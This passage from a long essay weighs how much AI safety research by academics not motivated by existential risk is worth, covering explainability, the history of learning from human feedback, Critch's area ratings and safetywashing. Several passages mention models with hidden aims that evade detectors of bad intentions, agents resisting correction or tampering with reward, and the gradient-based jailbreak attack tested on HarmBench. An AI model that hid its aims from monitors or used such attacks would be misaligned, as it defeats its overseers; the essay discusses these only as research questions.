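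That is one practitioner's opinion. He had listed about thirty explainability methods in early 2020, but he did not say how he reached 90%. He cited Adebayo and colleagues as showing that the most popular methods are useless for understanding a model's mechanism, and Hase and colleagues as showing that popular methods don't help people much to predict what a model will do. He credited only the work of Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI with reaching the level of neurons and their connections. He warned that such work takes a lot of effort and that its tools may not carry over to new kinds of model. A doctoral student under the usual pressure to publish would probably choose the coloured scans.

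The team's aim also affects when it stops. If the aim is trust, the team can stop once the doctors say they trust the model. Dan complained that researchers often don't measure even that, let alone whether the trust is warranted. Someone who feared that the model had hidden aims would carry on until the method could predict its behaviour in untested situations. A commenter under *PSA* suggested that the same thing happens in alignment work generally, and that people whose goal is to align current systems will gravitate towards methods that work only while the systems are weak, because those methods offer the easiest gains.

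A model that reads scans has no aims to hide, so the team never tests its method on a model that is trying to mislead it. Yudkowsky objects that a graph of what a model attends to doesn't help someone who needs to know whether it was planning to kill us. Even if a detector of bad intentions works, developers who train a model until the detector stops reporting anything partly remove the intentions and partly produce ones that the detector misses. A team that has worked only with honest models will not have met this problem, and an engineer who later uses its method on a more capable system may rely on the method too much.

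Successful research can also do harm by making AI more capable, for example if the coloured scans reveal a fault that the team then repairs. Funders who worry about this look for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, as Christiano does in his undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*. For explainability, the effect on capabilities may be small, because Dan had found few non-trivial examples of explanations that helped anyone fix a model.

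The effect on deployment may be larger. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a system's release until it is solved. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that solving such a problem brings the release forward, which leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't understand. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. Work on tools whose explanations satisfy hospitals and regulators is a good example.

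One commenter doubted that leaders wait for solutions at all. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Solving obvious problems doesn't speed up a release if leaders would have gone ahead anyway. Dai also reports a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some legible problems, such as the alignment of current models, before they can solve the obscure ones.

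If a tenth of explainability projects bear on existential safety, as Dan believed, and each of those is worth a fifth of an insider's project, then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the value remains. That is the 98% loss that Kovařík would not have been too surprised by, even though explainability sounds relevant to existential safety. Both fractions are impressions, however, and Dan's is some years old. When he wrote, he was still waiting to see whether Olah's tools would work on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Interpretability has since become the largest topic among safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences, but that count is based on titles and abstracts, so it can't show how many of those papers test a model that conceals something.

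### Whether persuasion would be enough

Kovařík's hope of huge gains applies to the university team if its members chose coloured scans because they had never heard of the concern about hidden aims. Others in this camp think the problem is more than a lack of information.

Wentworth thinks the obstacle is mostly a lack of skill. He blames university clubs for recruiting fairly typical science and engineering students, who cannot see how to start on the hard problems. In his experience, people need roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, and he has found no substitute for years of technical study. But he says physicists who grasp the hard parts tend to see ways to approach them immediately, so explaining the problem to people with that training could achieve a lot. He would like them to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that the field's rewards do not draw them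 towards easier work. He is much more hopeful about outsiders than Yudkowsky is.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who says he spent about a decade on the problem, is closer to Yudkowsky. His 2025 post *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of alignment* argues that the most important problems tend to be hard for others to understand, which makes funding, jobs and mentors scarce. He adds that nobody can learn what the problems are by reading, because the field has not managed to state them well. If he is right, an academic could accept every argument about existential risk and still not know what to work on.

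A commenter under Christiano's post found it "insane" to expect progress only from people who discovered the problem for themselves, since nobody demands that of climate researchers. Christiano also rejects the idea that other people's failure to write Yudkowsky's list shows they are unlikely to contribute. He says ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in the list, and that about half of them are also in the list. Other people had therefore noticed such difficulties but had written a different document. This counts against Yudkowsky's test, but it is little evidence about academics who aren't motivated by existential risk, since ARC is itself a risk-focused organisation.

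### A definition that sometimes asks for a plan

The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives less weight to motive. The definition covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Interpretability counts to the extent that it helps people analyse whether a system's future behaviour, perhaps in unfamiliar situations, could cause such a catastrophe. The coloured scans would probably fail this test, but a tool that exposed hidden plans would pass regardless of who built it or why.

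Work on preventing lesser disasters, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending, does not automatically count. Neither does work that makes AI more competent in general, such as better generative models. Both qualify only as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying them to minimize existential risk", so the same experiment on avoiding collisions can count in one laboratory and not in another. The requirement makes sense, because a safer car does not by itself affect the risk of extinction, and someone has to work out how to extend the method to systems that do. But the wording does not require everyone who carries out the work to share the plan's aim.

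The Future of Life Institute also counts research that solves problems existential-risk researchers have identified as important, and new benchmarks (standard tests) that make those problems easier for the AI community to work on. Existential-risk researchers could then state a problem and leave outsiders to solve it. Yudkowsky would expect little from this, because he doubts that the outsiders could tell a real solution from an apparent one.

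### Christiano's reply and the role of verification

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and standards for interpretability that they cannot yet meet. They can also study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the half of the problems that Yudkowsky expects to stay hidden. Failing to solve it would already be fatal, so those problems would no longer matter.

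Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky moves too quickly from the failure of one technique to pessimism about all research on it, since future researchers can choose different details. He calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of its current state, though he agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic. He argues that MIRI's failure to find a formula for a system that would let itself be shut down is weak evidence that none exists, because MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If that is right, those fields have skills that alignment research could use.

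Their disagreement over how easily solutions can be checked matters most for the motivation discount. Christiano says that in almost every area of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than producing one. Where that is true, a researcher's motive should matter little, because a wrong answer will fail the test. But if nobody can check the answer, the researcher has to judge when to stop, and one who wants a publication will probably stop too early.

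Both situations can arise within explainability. Suppose that someone trains a hundred models, gives twenty of them a hidden aim and records which ones. The university team could compete to find the twenty, caring only about winning and not about extinction, and anyone could score its answer against the record. Yudkowsky argues that experiments of this kind help only if researchers foresee the problems that will arise later, bring them about early, and find solutions that still work on the real thing. A score shows only that the method worked on these hundred models. Researchers must still judge whether a planted aim resembles one that a far more capable system would develop by itself, and Shlegeris's focused attention seems hardest to replace in making that judgement.

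Formal methods prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A commenter under Leech's post pointed out that researchers are adapting these proofs to neural networks although nobody has a specification for "doesn't manipulate us" or "is aligned". Better proofs do little for alignment until someone writes one. The people who can then produce the proofs may be academics who never thought about existential risk.

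## The case that research should be judged by its content, whatever its motive

If someone does write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us" and a mathematician proves that a neural network meets it, the proof is equally valid whether she wanted to save humanity or finish her doctorate. People who hold the third position on the motivation discount apply the same reasoning to AI safety research in general.

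In a 2022 forum discussion of what technical alignment researchers were working on, one commenter argued that some work done for other reasons could reduce existential risk and is more relevant than work motivated by that risk. The commenter concluded that the community would have to evaluate technical content instead of motives, partly so that research funding could grow. Motives are also hard to find out. Another reader had spent about two hours on academics' papers and websites and could summarise the work fairly quickly, but struggled to tell why the academics had done it. A third noted that one paper may come from a mix of an interesting machine-learning problem, a student's own interests and some thoughts about safety.

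The claim that some outside work is more relevant is modest and compatible with a heavy discount. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of insiders' projects and 1% of outsiders' projects reach a hard problem. Outside work is then discounted by 80% on average, but each outside project in that 1% is worth more than 95% of insiders' projects.

The stronger claim, that motive adds nothing once one has read the work, can be written as:

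**expected value given content and motive = expected value given content alone**

A paper's content includes its topic, method, test cases and results. If content alone determines a paper's value, academics may still do less useful work on average, because they more often choose coloured scans over a trace of the model's computation, but a reader can see that choice in the paper. A reader can also see that a team stopped early, because the test on a model that conceals something is missing. Judging by content alone is less plausible for a grant proposal, because the work doesn't exist yet. The funder has to predict what the researcher will do when the first plan fails, and that may depend on the researcher's motive.

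### What peer-reviewed safety research contains

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed mostly peer-reviewed research to find out which risks and remedies it covers. They searched two scholarly indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word linked to a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts, they kept 383, or about one in seven.

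The review excluded papers that were not mainly about AI or that applied only to one narrow domain. It also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. So the review does select by motive, but a much broader one than concern about extinction.

The 383 papers deal with eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least:

| Type of risk | Examples |
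|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels, corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can follow, privacy violations |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, models that are slow to retrain |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Hostile inputs, poisoned training data |
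| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward |

The largest group of papers develops algorithms and tests them, for example classifiers that tolerate noisy data. Many others train agents in simulation or offer benchmarks and other ways to analyse existing systems. About 10% present algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments, while the tested algorithms often lack proven guarantees. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think this work continues the engineering that made aircraft and nuclear power safer, and that it refutes the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

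This is convincing as a description of the published field, but the review sorted papers by topic and method and did not rate how much any of them would help against existential risk. The few papers that discuss that risk directly are in the smallest group. The largest group is large partly because the search included the word "robust", which is a standard term in statistics for methods that tolerate outliers. The review also acknowledges that it leaves out forum posts and most preprints, which contain much of the insiders' work. It therefore shows that much safety research has other aims, but not how useful that research is against existential risk.

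One of the influential papers on monitoring does support judging papers individually. It presents sanity checks for saliency maps, the coloured scans in the earlier example, and is apparently the work by Adebayo and colleagues that the radiology commenter cited against popular explainability methods. A funder who dismissed explainability as a topic would also have missed one of the best criticisms of it.

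### Three costs of tying safety to existential risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name three drawbacks of presenting AI safety as necessarily concerned with existential risk. This framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It could lead the public to think that the field deals only with extinction. People who reject the predictions of catastrophe may also resist safety measures. This third drawback ought to worry people in the field most. A legislator who supports mandatory testing because she wants reliable products might oppose it once she associates it with a scenario she finds absurd.

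A review of papers cannot measure how researchers, voters or legislators react, so these costs remain conjectures. *The role of academia in AI Safety* offers one piece of testimony, that its author felt "Pascal mugged" on first hearing the argument, meaning pressed to make a sacrifice because of a tiny chance of enormous stakes. A commenter replied that if the community drops its focus on existential risk, academia may not help with the problem that needs solving. The commenter had once worried about discussing AI safety too much because it seemed weird, but came to see that as a mistake.

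There is a little evidence on the related complaint that talk of existential risk takes attention away from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and invasion of privacy. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why such talk could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. If the two fields compete for a fixed amount of attention, one gains what the other loses. But interest in one may also increase the total, and the other may then gain too.

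Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, which found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose after the wave of publicity about existential risk that spring. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. Häggström considers neither result conclusive. The results count somewhat against the fear that existential risk distracts from AI ethics, but neither study tested whether people who reject predictions of existential risk also turn against safety rules.

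### Peer review, concrete problems and mentors

If research should be judged by its content, academia has long experience of doing that. *The role of academia in AI Safety* defends the pressure to publish and suggests that vague problems may keep out some extraordinary researchers who already think the subject is important. It also points to a shortage of experienced people to train newcomers, and suggests that well-defined subproblems, perhaps simplified ones, would make it easier for senior academics to supervise safety work. Students would then get regular criticism from a supervisor who knows the relevant techniques, whether or not the supervisor worries about extinction.

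One commenter proposed that the existing safety community create alignment's equivalent of the ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest. Academics would then build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in that contest changed the field.

Another commenter, Steven, doubted that academics are better at solving well-defined problems. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a model, had been well defined for at least two years, but that a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. His critic replied that most important advances in interpretability as a whole came from academia, and cited two methods, SHAP and LIME. Both explain a model's outputs after the fact, the kind of work that the radiology commenter thought nearly worthless for existential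 safety. Steven and his critic could agree on who had invented each method and still disagree about who had made progress, because they wanted interpretability for different purposes.

Simon, who had complained that publication rewards quick subproblems, added that finding easy subproblems whose solutions together make AI safe is probably much harder than solving them. Peer review does little about this, because a referee can confirm that a classifier resists noise without considering whether that brings anyone closer to controlling a more capable system. Simon also thought academia might solve alignment in a hundred years when the world needed it in ten.

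A commenter named Lukas feared that watered-down problems would mislead people into thinking alignment is easy. He suspected that anyone able to simplify the problem usefully might already have solved the hardest part. The post's author replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that researchers often know where to stop simplifying. Researchers may know this in a mature field, where earlier failures have taught them which details matter, but it is harder to believe in alignment, where they still disagree about what the problem is.

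Steven proposed deciding case by case, since some projects on his list suited academia very well and others were a terrible fit. He suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would spend the money on whatever its professors would have done anyway and put "AGI safety" in the press release. A donor who instead funded a particular project led by a particular professor could, he thought, compare it on its merits with projects elsewhere. Any funder who relies on descriptions risks paying for relabelled work, and the obvious protection is to read the technical content.

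### Near-term and long-term concerns

The dispute over motive overlaps with an older one about whether to study present or future AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was the wrong one to focus on. He proposed new factions that depend on motive, one of them made up of people who develop AI for intellectual reasons.

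*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the two sets of concerns are connected. Research directions, policies and collaborations that begin with present problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people concerned with the distant future should pay attention to them. People working on present problems could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. This gives each group a reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't show how much a typical paper on privacy contributes to avoiding extinction.

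Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The labels hide some combinations altogether, such as injustices that today's algorithms could make permanent.

They also lead people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk now.

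They regard certainty and extremity as motives. Some researchers choose a problem because they understand it well, others because it could be enormous, and these preferences favor different problems. They advise researchers to state such assumptions openly, whereas the 2022 commenter wanted evaluators to look past motives. The two recommendations are compatible if readers use a stated motive to understand what the work is for but give the work no extra credit for it.

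Häggström would drop the terms "near-term" and "long-term". In 2021, estimates of the time until AI reaches a critical level still tended to be decades, but by 2024 many were under ten years, and he found it confusing to call an event that close long-term. He also thought that a more important question underlies the quarrel, whether the existential risk is real, which new terms can't settle. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further, arguing that the best conception of the discipline has no sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser risks.

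In practice, safety and ethics researchers still work mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. However, they classified papers by keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the researchers may be less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

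Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how far they engage with the other field and combine its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and 59 papers as "critical bridging", which looks for shared work while being open about disagreements. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who publishes a better training algorithm may have had no reason to discuss fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields start from shared problems, such as how machines reason, and leave open whether their communities or worldviews can be reconciled. Their recommendation extends the argument for judging research by its content to whole fields, since people can work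 on the same problem for different reasons.

### Who would judge the content

To judge how useful a paper is, an evaluator needs a purpose in mind. Under the content view, the author can therefore ignore existential risk, but the evaluator has to think hard about it. The Future of Life Institute's definition works this way for most technical research. An ordinary referee assesses novelty and correctness, so someone else has to assess relevance.

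Lukas thought the best judges of talent were people whose own work the alignment community already values, and that their interviews and work tests were adequate. But few people have the expertise, and those who do are very busy. *The role of academia in AI Safety* expressed doubt that the community could identify good researchers at all. Participants in the 2022 discussion suggested that authors could reduce the burden by explaining a paper's relevance to safety, in a blog post if the paper has no room for it. An academic who has never considered existential risk can't write that explanation, so an insider would have to.

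The accuracy of the judges determines whether they can safely ignore motive. Take the 150 papers with a tie to a safety organisation and the 804 without one from the 2026 conference count, and suppose that 20% of the first group and 4% of the second are useful against existential risk. These percentages are invented, but they correspond to a discount of 80%. There are then 30 useful inside papers and about 32 useful outside papers, so a funder who reads only insiders misses half of what is useful. Now suppose that a judge recognises 80% of useful papers but also approves some useless ones by mistake:

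| Useless papers approved by mistake | Approved inside papers that are useful | Approved outside papers that are useful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 of 36 (67%) | 26 of 103 (25%) |
| 1% | 24 of 25 (95%) | 26 of 33 (77%) |
| None | 24 of 24 | 26 of 26 |

A careless judge's approval means much less for an outsider's paper than for an insider's, so a funder would be right to consider who wrote it. The author's affiliation matters less as the judge improves, and not at all if the judge is perfect. Whether such judges exist depends on how easily anyone can check the answer, and for the hardest problems a judge would need the foresight that Yudkowsky thinks almost nobody has.

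### Where the two views would differ in practice

Both views allow for a large average discount, so measuring the average wouldn't decide between them. A better test would remove names, affiliations and statements of purpose from a few hundred alignment papers, have experts rate how much each one helps, and check some years later which ones proved useful. If content is enough to judge a paper by, inside and outside papers with the same rating should prove equally useful. If Shlegeris is right that the core problems need focused attention, the outside papers should prove less useful than their ratings suggested, especially on problems whose answers nobody could check at the time of the rating.

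The two views also predict different results from a well-specified challenge, such as finding which models have been given hidden aims. If only content matters, a team that cares only about winning should produce methods that work as well in later use as those of researchers concerned about existential risk. Shlegeris's view suggests that the team could win, but that its method would fail more often on models whose hidden aims nobody planted.

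## Where useful safety methods came from, and how far ordinary topics overlap with existential risk

Some safety methods are old enough that we can trace their origins. Shlegeris believes that research with other aims adds almost nothing to the hard problems. If so, the methods that insiders value most should owe little to outsiders, whereas they should often draw on outsiders' work if Leech is right.

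### Leech's list and Shlegeris's retort

As a quick check on his model, Leech listed the academic work with a bearing on alignment that he knew of in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*:

| Academic work | Leech's date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 2000 | Defines an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power |
| Gödel machines | 2003 | Rewrite their own code once they have proved that the change is an improvement |
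| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2004–2016 | Infers what someone wants from how they behave |
| Imitation learning | – | Copies behaviour that someone demonstrates |
| Active learning: TAMER, active reward learning | 2009, 2014 | Learns a task from a person's feedback |
| Empowerment | 2005 | Measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings |
| Adversarial training | 2015 | Trains a model on inputs designed to fool it |
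| Michael Wooldridge's work on agents | – | Applies game theory and the theory of collective choice to AI agents |

He then admitted that two pieces of insider work from 2019 seemed more significant than these. One was Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single agent. The other was the theory of mesa-optimisers, systems that develop their own objective during training, which may differ from the one their developers trained them on.

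Shlegeris replied that this did not fit Leech's claim about the two groups' productivity. He counted nine academic results over two decades (the table has nine if TAMER and active reward learning count separately) and two better ones from insiders in a single year. If those two results were worth at least as much as the nine, insiders produced at least twenty times as much value per year as the academics on the list. The two groups could then be equally productive only if the list covered no more than a twentieth of what academia had contributed.

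Leech answered that he had never claimed to be systematic. The nine were notable things he had happened across, and he took it as a good sign that he could name that many despite his shallow knowledge of AI. Shlegeris can't have thought the list complete either, because his own 70 to 30 split gave outsiders nearly half as much credit as insiders, not a twentieth.

The comparison is also between different kinds of work, since most of the academic entries are techniques or formal definitions, while the two insider results describe what advanced AI might look like and how it might go wrong. Someone who has read about mesa-optimisers knows what to worry about but still needs tools to find one. Insiders have long borrowed technical tools. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts that formal work on existential safety in the 2000s adopted decision theory and Bayesian methods,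 as did AI research in general.

### Learning from human feedback

The clearest case of borrowing is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This works well for a game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a score for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people compare examples of behaviour.

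A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, of what the system did and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score. The system then trains to raise its predicted score, and people compare clips of its new behaviour. The reward model turns scores into predictions as follows:

**P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))**

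R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If the person keeps choosing the second, training lowers the first clip's score and raises the second's.

The six researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, tested this on Atari games and simulated robots. The system learned most of the original tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, without access to the real score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

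The paper gives two motives within a few lines of each other. The practical one is that many useful tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and solving this would greatly extend what reinforcement learning can do. The other is the insiders' worry about misalignment between our values and the objectives of AI systems, which the paper traces to the same difficulty. It cites Bostrom, Stuart Russell and a paper led by Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote this one, and says that communicating our real objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

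Outsiders supplied most of the components. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. The formula for predicting choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Four items from Leech's list also appear among the related work they cite: inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning, TAMER and, apparently, active reward learning. Bradley and Terry cannot have been thinking of AI risk, and probably few of the others were, since so few people were working on it at the time.

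The 2017 paper's own contribution was scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked with systems that could move in four independent ways and with features that people had coded by hand. The new method handled systems that could move in dozens of ways, and it learned Atari games directly from the screen. By using short clips, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work with less than ten times the human effort. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a review of the field, also describes the paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep learning.

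Someone else might have taken this step soon afterwards. Christiano and colleagues place their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning, and cite half a dozen other examples. If someone else would have done it, the risk-motivated authors brought the method forward by some months or years, and they may also have made sure that people who cared about alignment knew how to use it. This fits the view of a commenter under Leech's post, who expected fundamental advances to come by luck from academics free to follow their interests. The commenter thought the engineers who build a particular powerful system would be the ones to make it safe, just as the Wright brothers would have had little to say about the safety of a modern jet.

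### Adversarial testing, interpretability and written principles

Much of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, grew out of research on image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. They presented this as a puzzling property of the networks, not as a danger to humanity. Researchers later developed attacks such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the network's error.

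A later attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient, also uses the model's gradients to choose a string of text that makes it comply with a harmful request. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls the two attacks direct analogues and tests the newer one on HarmBench, a set of 410 behaviours that break laws or norms. HarmBench's first author, Mantas Mazeika, works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. So someone in the existential-risk community helped build the standard test for an attack based on an idea from outside it.

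Interpretability research has at least two origins. One is the work of people who wanted to rely on a model's decisions in medicine or criminal justice. Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, cites a 2015 paper by Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and others as highly valuable to existential safety. According to its title, its aim was "building a better stroke prediction model". The other origin is the mechanistic work of Chris Olah and his collaborators. Leech placed Olah among the researchers who expect work on current systems to help with alignment, but he was guessing from their public statements and choice of work.

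Training on written principles is the newest of the four methods. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. It then uses the list to judge which of two answers is less harmful, which human raters did before. Anthropic said it wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems as they become more capable, a motive close to the insiders' concerns. But the model's judgements train a reward model much as human judgements did in 2017, so the method depends on the same earlier work by outsiders.

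### How much such histories can prove

These cases refute the claim that outside work contributes nothing to the methods insiders develop, but they don't show how often it contributes. A researcher who traces a successful method back to earlier work will always find some, but will miss the thousands of papers that led nowhere, which also affect the motivation discount.

The choice of cases also affects the answer, because AI companies adopt methods that improve their products, and outsiders had the most reason to work on those methods. Tracing the origins of work on embedded agency or the control of scheming systems would probably reveal more insiders. Critch estimated in 2020 that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI.

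Stated motives are poor evidence as well. Researchers write introductions to persuade reviewers, so someone worried about extinction may not mention it, while someone who isn't may cite Bostrom to look topical. People also change their minds. Russell co-wrote an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and by 2017 other researchers were citing him for his concerns about misalignment.

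There is also no neat way to divide the credit when a method needed both groups. Suppose learning from human feedback would have arrived three years later without the academic groundwork and two years later without the insiders. Neither group's work would have been enough by itself, so these delays wouldn't justify giving academia three fifths of the credit and the insiders two fifths.

Researchers who aren't concerned with existential risk sometimes work on the right problem without being noticed by those who are. According to Critch, *User/Agent Value Alignment*, which Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter published in 2002, was the first paper to bring the concept of alignment into AI research. He thought it made a reasonably good start on defining the problem. As far as he knew, it was not motivated by existential risk, and none of the later risk-motivated work on alignment cited it. The paper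 would score well on relevance, but it seems to have contributed almost nothing to that later work.

### Critch's ratings of research areas

Even a complete history of learning from human feedback would not show whether the method makes extinction less likely, and Critch (2020) doubted that it does. After two years of work on a long report about AI and existential risk, Critch wrote *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored ten existing research areas on several scales, each out of ten. "Helpfulness" means how much the likely uses of an area's results would help existential safety, including uses by people who don't care about it. "Educational value" means how much a researcher who does care would learn from working in the area. "Neglect" compares the technical progress made so far with the progress needed.

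| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
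| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective and said he had deferred to essentially nobody in making them. They date from November 2020, before chatbots were in wide use.

Critch gave the low scores mostly because of who he thought would use the results. He expected robustness research to help companies deploy more AI sooner, and preference learning to help them design products that people want and advertisements that people click on. He thought alignment research in general would also speed up the release of powerful systems, leaving less time to negotiate treaties on their use. Most alignment research is about one AI system serving one person or organisation. Critch was more worried about what happens when many systems serve many people with conflicting interests.

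The areas at the top of Critch's table help society to govern AI. A government can more easily demand something of companies if researchers have already shown that it is possible. A company can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the necessary algorithms are ten years away, but less easily if they are one year away or already exist. Critch gave fairness research a relatively high score partly because it meets a demand that the public already makes. Interpretability could also help rival countries check each other's systems and so agree on limits.

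Discussing accountability, Critch compared AI developers with drug companies. A drug company needs authorisation before it develops a virus, and it must follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders audit them. When he wrote, almost no such rules applied to a company that built a dangerous AI system in a private laboratory. He hoped that researchers who had worked on making AI products accountable would start to demand accountability from the companies too.

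Agent foundations scored low on helpfulness because people could misuse a deep understanding of decision-making, for instance to manipulate the public, but it had the highest educational value of any area. Critch used a calculation to illustrate why such foundations matter. If people hand over some control to an AI system a million times, and each handover has a 99.99994% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.9999994^1,000,000, or about 55%.

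Christiano was the first to comment on the post, and he disagreed about the areas at the bottom. He saw a direct benefit in helping developers better control what their systems are trying to do, because fewer systems would then competently pursue things that nobody wants. He also questioned Critch's assumption about deployment. If companies release a system once it works 99% of the time, robustness research leads them to release it earlier but no more reliable. If they instead weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, better robustness methods will make the released system more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor, but neither of them had data.

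If Critch is right, researchers' motives are a poor guide to how relevant their work is to existential risk. He gave his lowest score, a 1, to preference learning, the area where risk-motivated researchers had contributed their best-known method. His highest scores mostly went to areas where researchers without that motive do most of the work. Interpretability, the largest topic among the safety papers in the 2026 conference count, got an 8. Preference learning is closely related to the second-largest topic, alignment training, and Critch did foresee that preference learning would grow quickly in the 2020s.

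His ratings are less useful for judging how much is lost within a topic. He noted that most research on fairness and social choice ignores existential safety, and he hoped that people who cared about it would join these areas and steer them. A high score therefore partly reflects what he thought an area could become.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Critch used his own judgement to decide which problems companies would solve anyway, while Ren and colleagues tried to measure this. They suspected that some benchmarks presented as tests of safety really measure how capable a model is. A developer could then build a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

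They first needed a single number for general capability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the tests on a common scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most:

**capability score = w₁ × score on test 1 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12**

This sum captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen scored −7.56. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are the same, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

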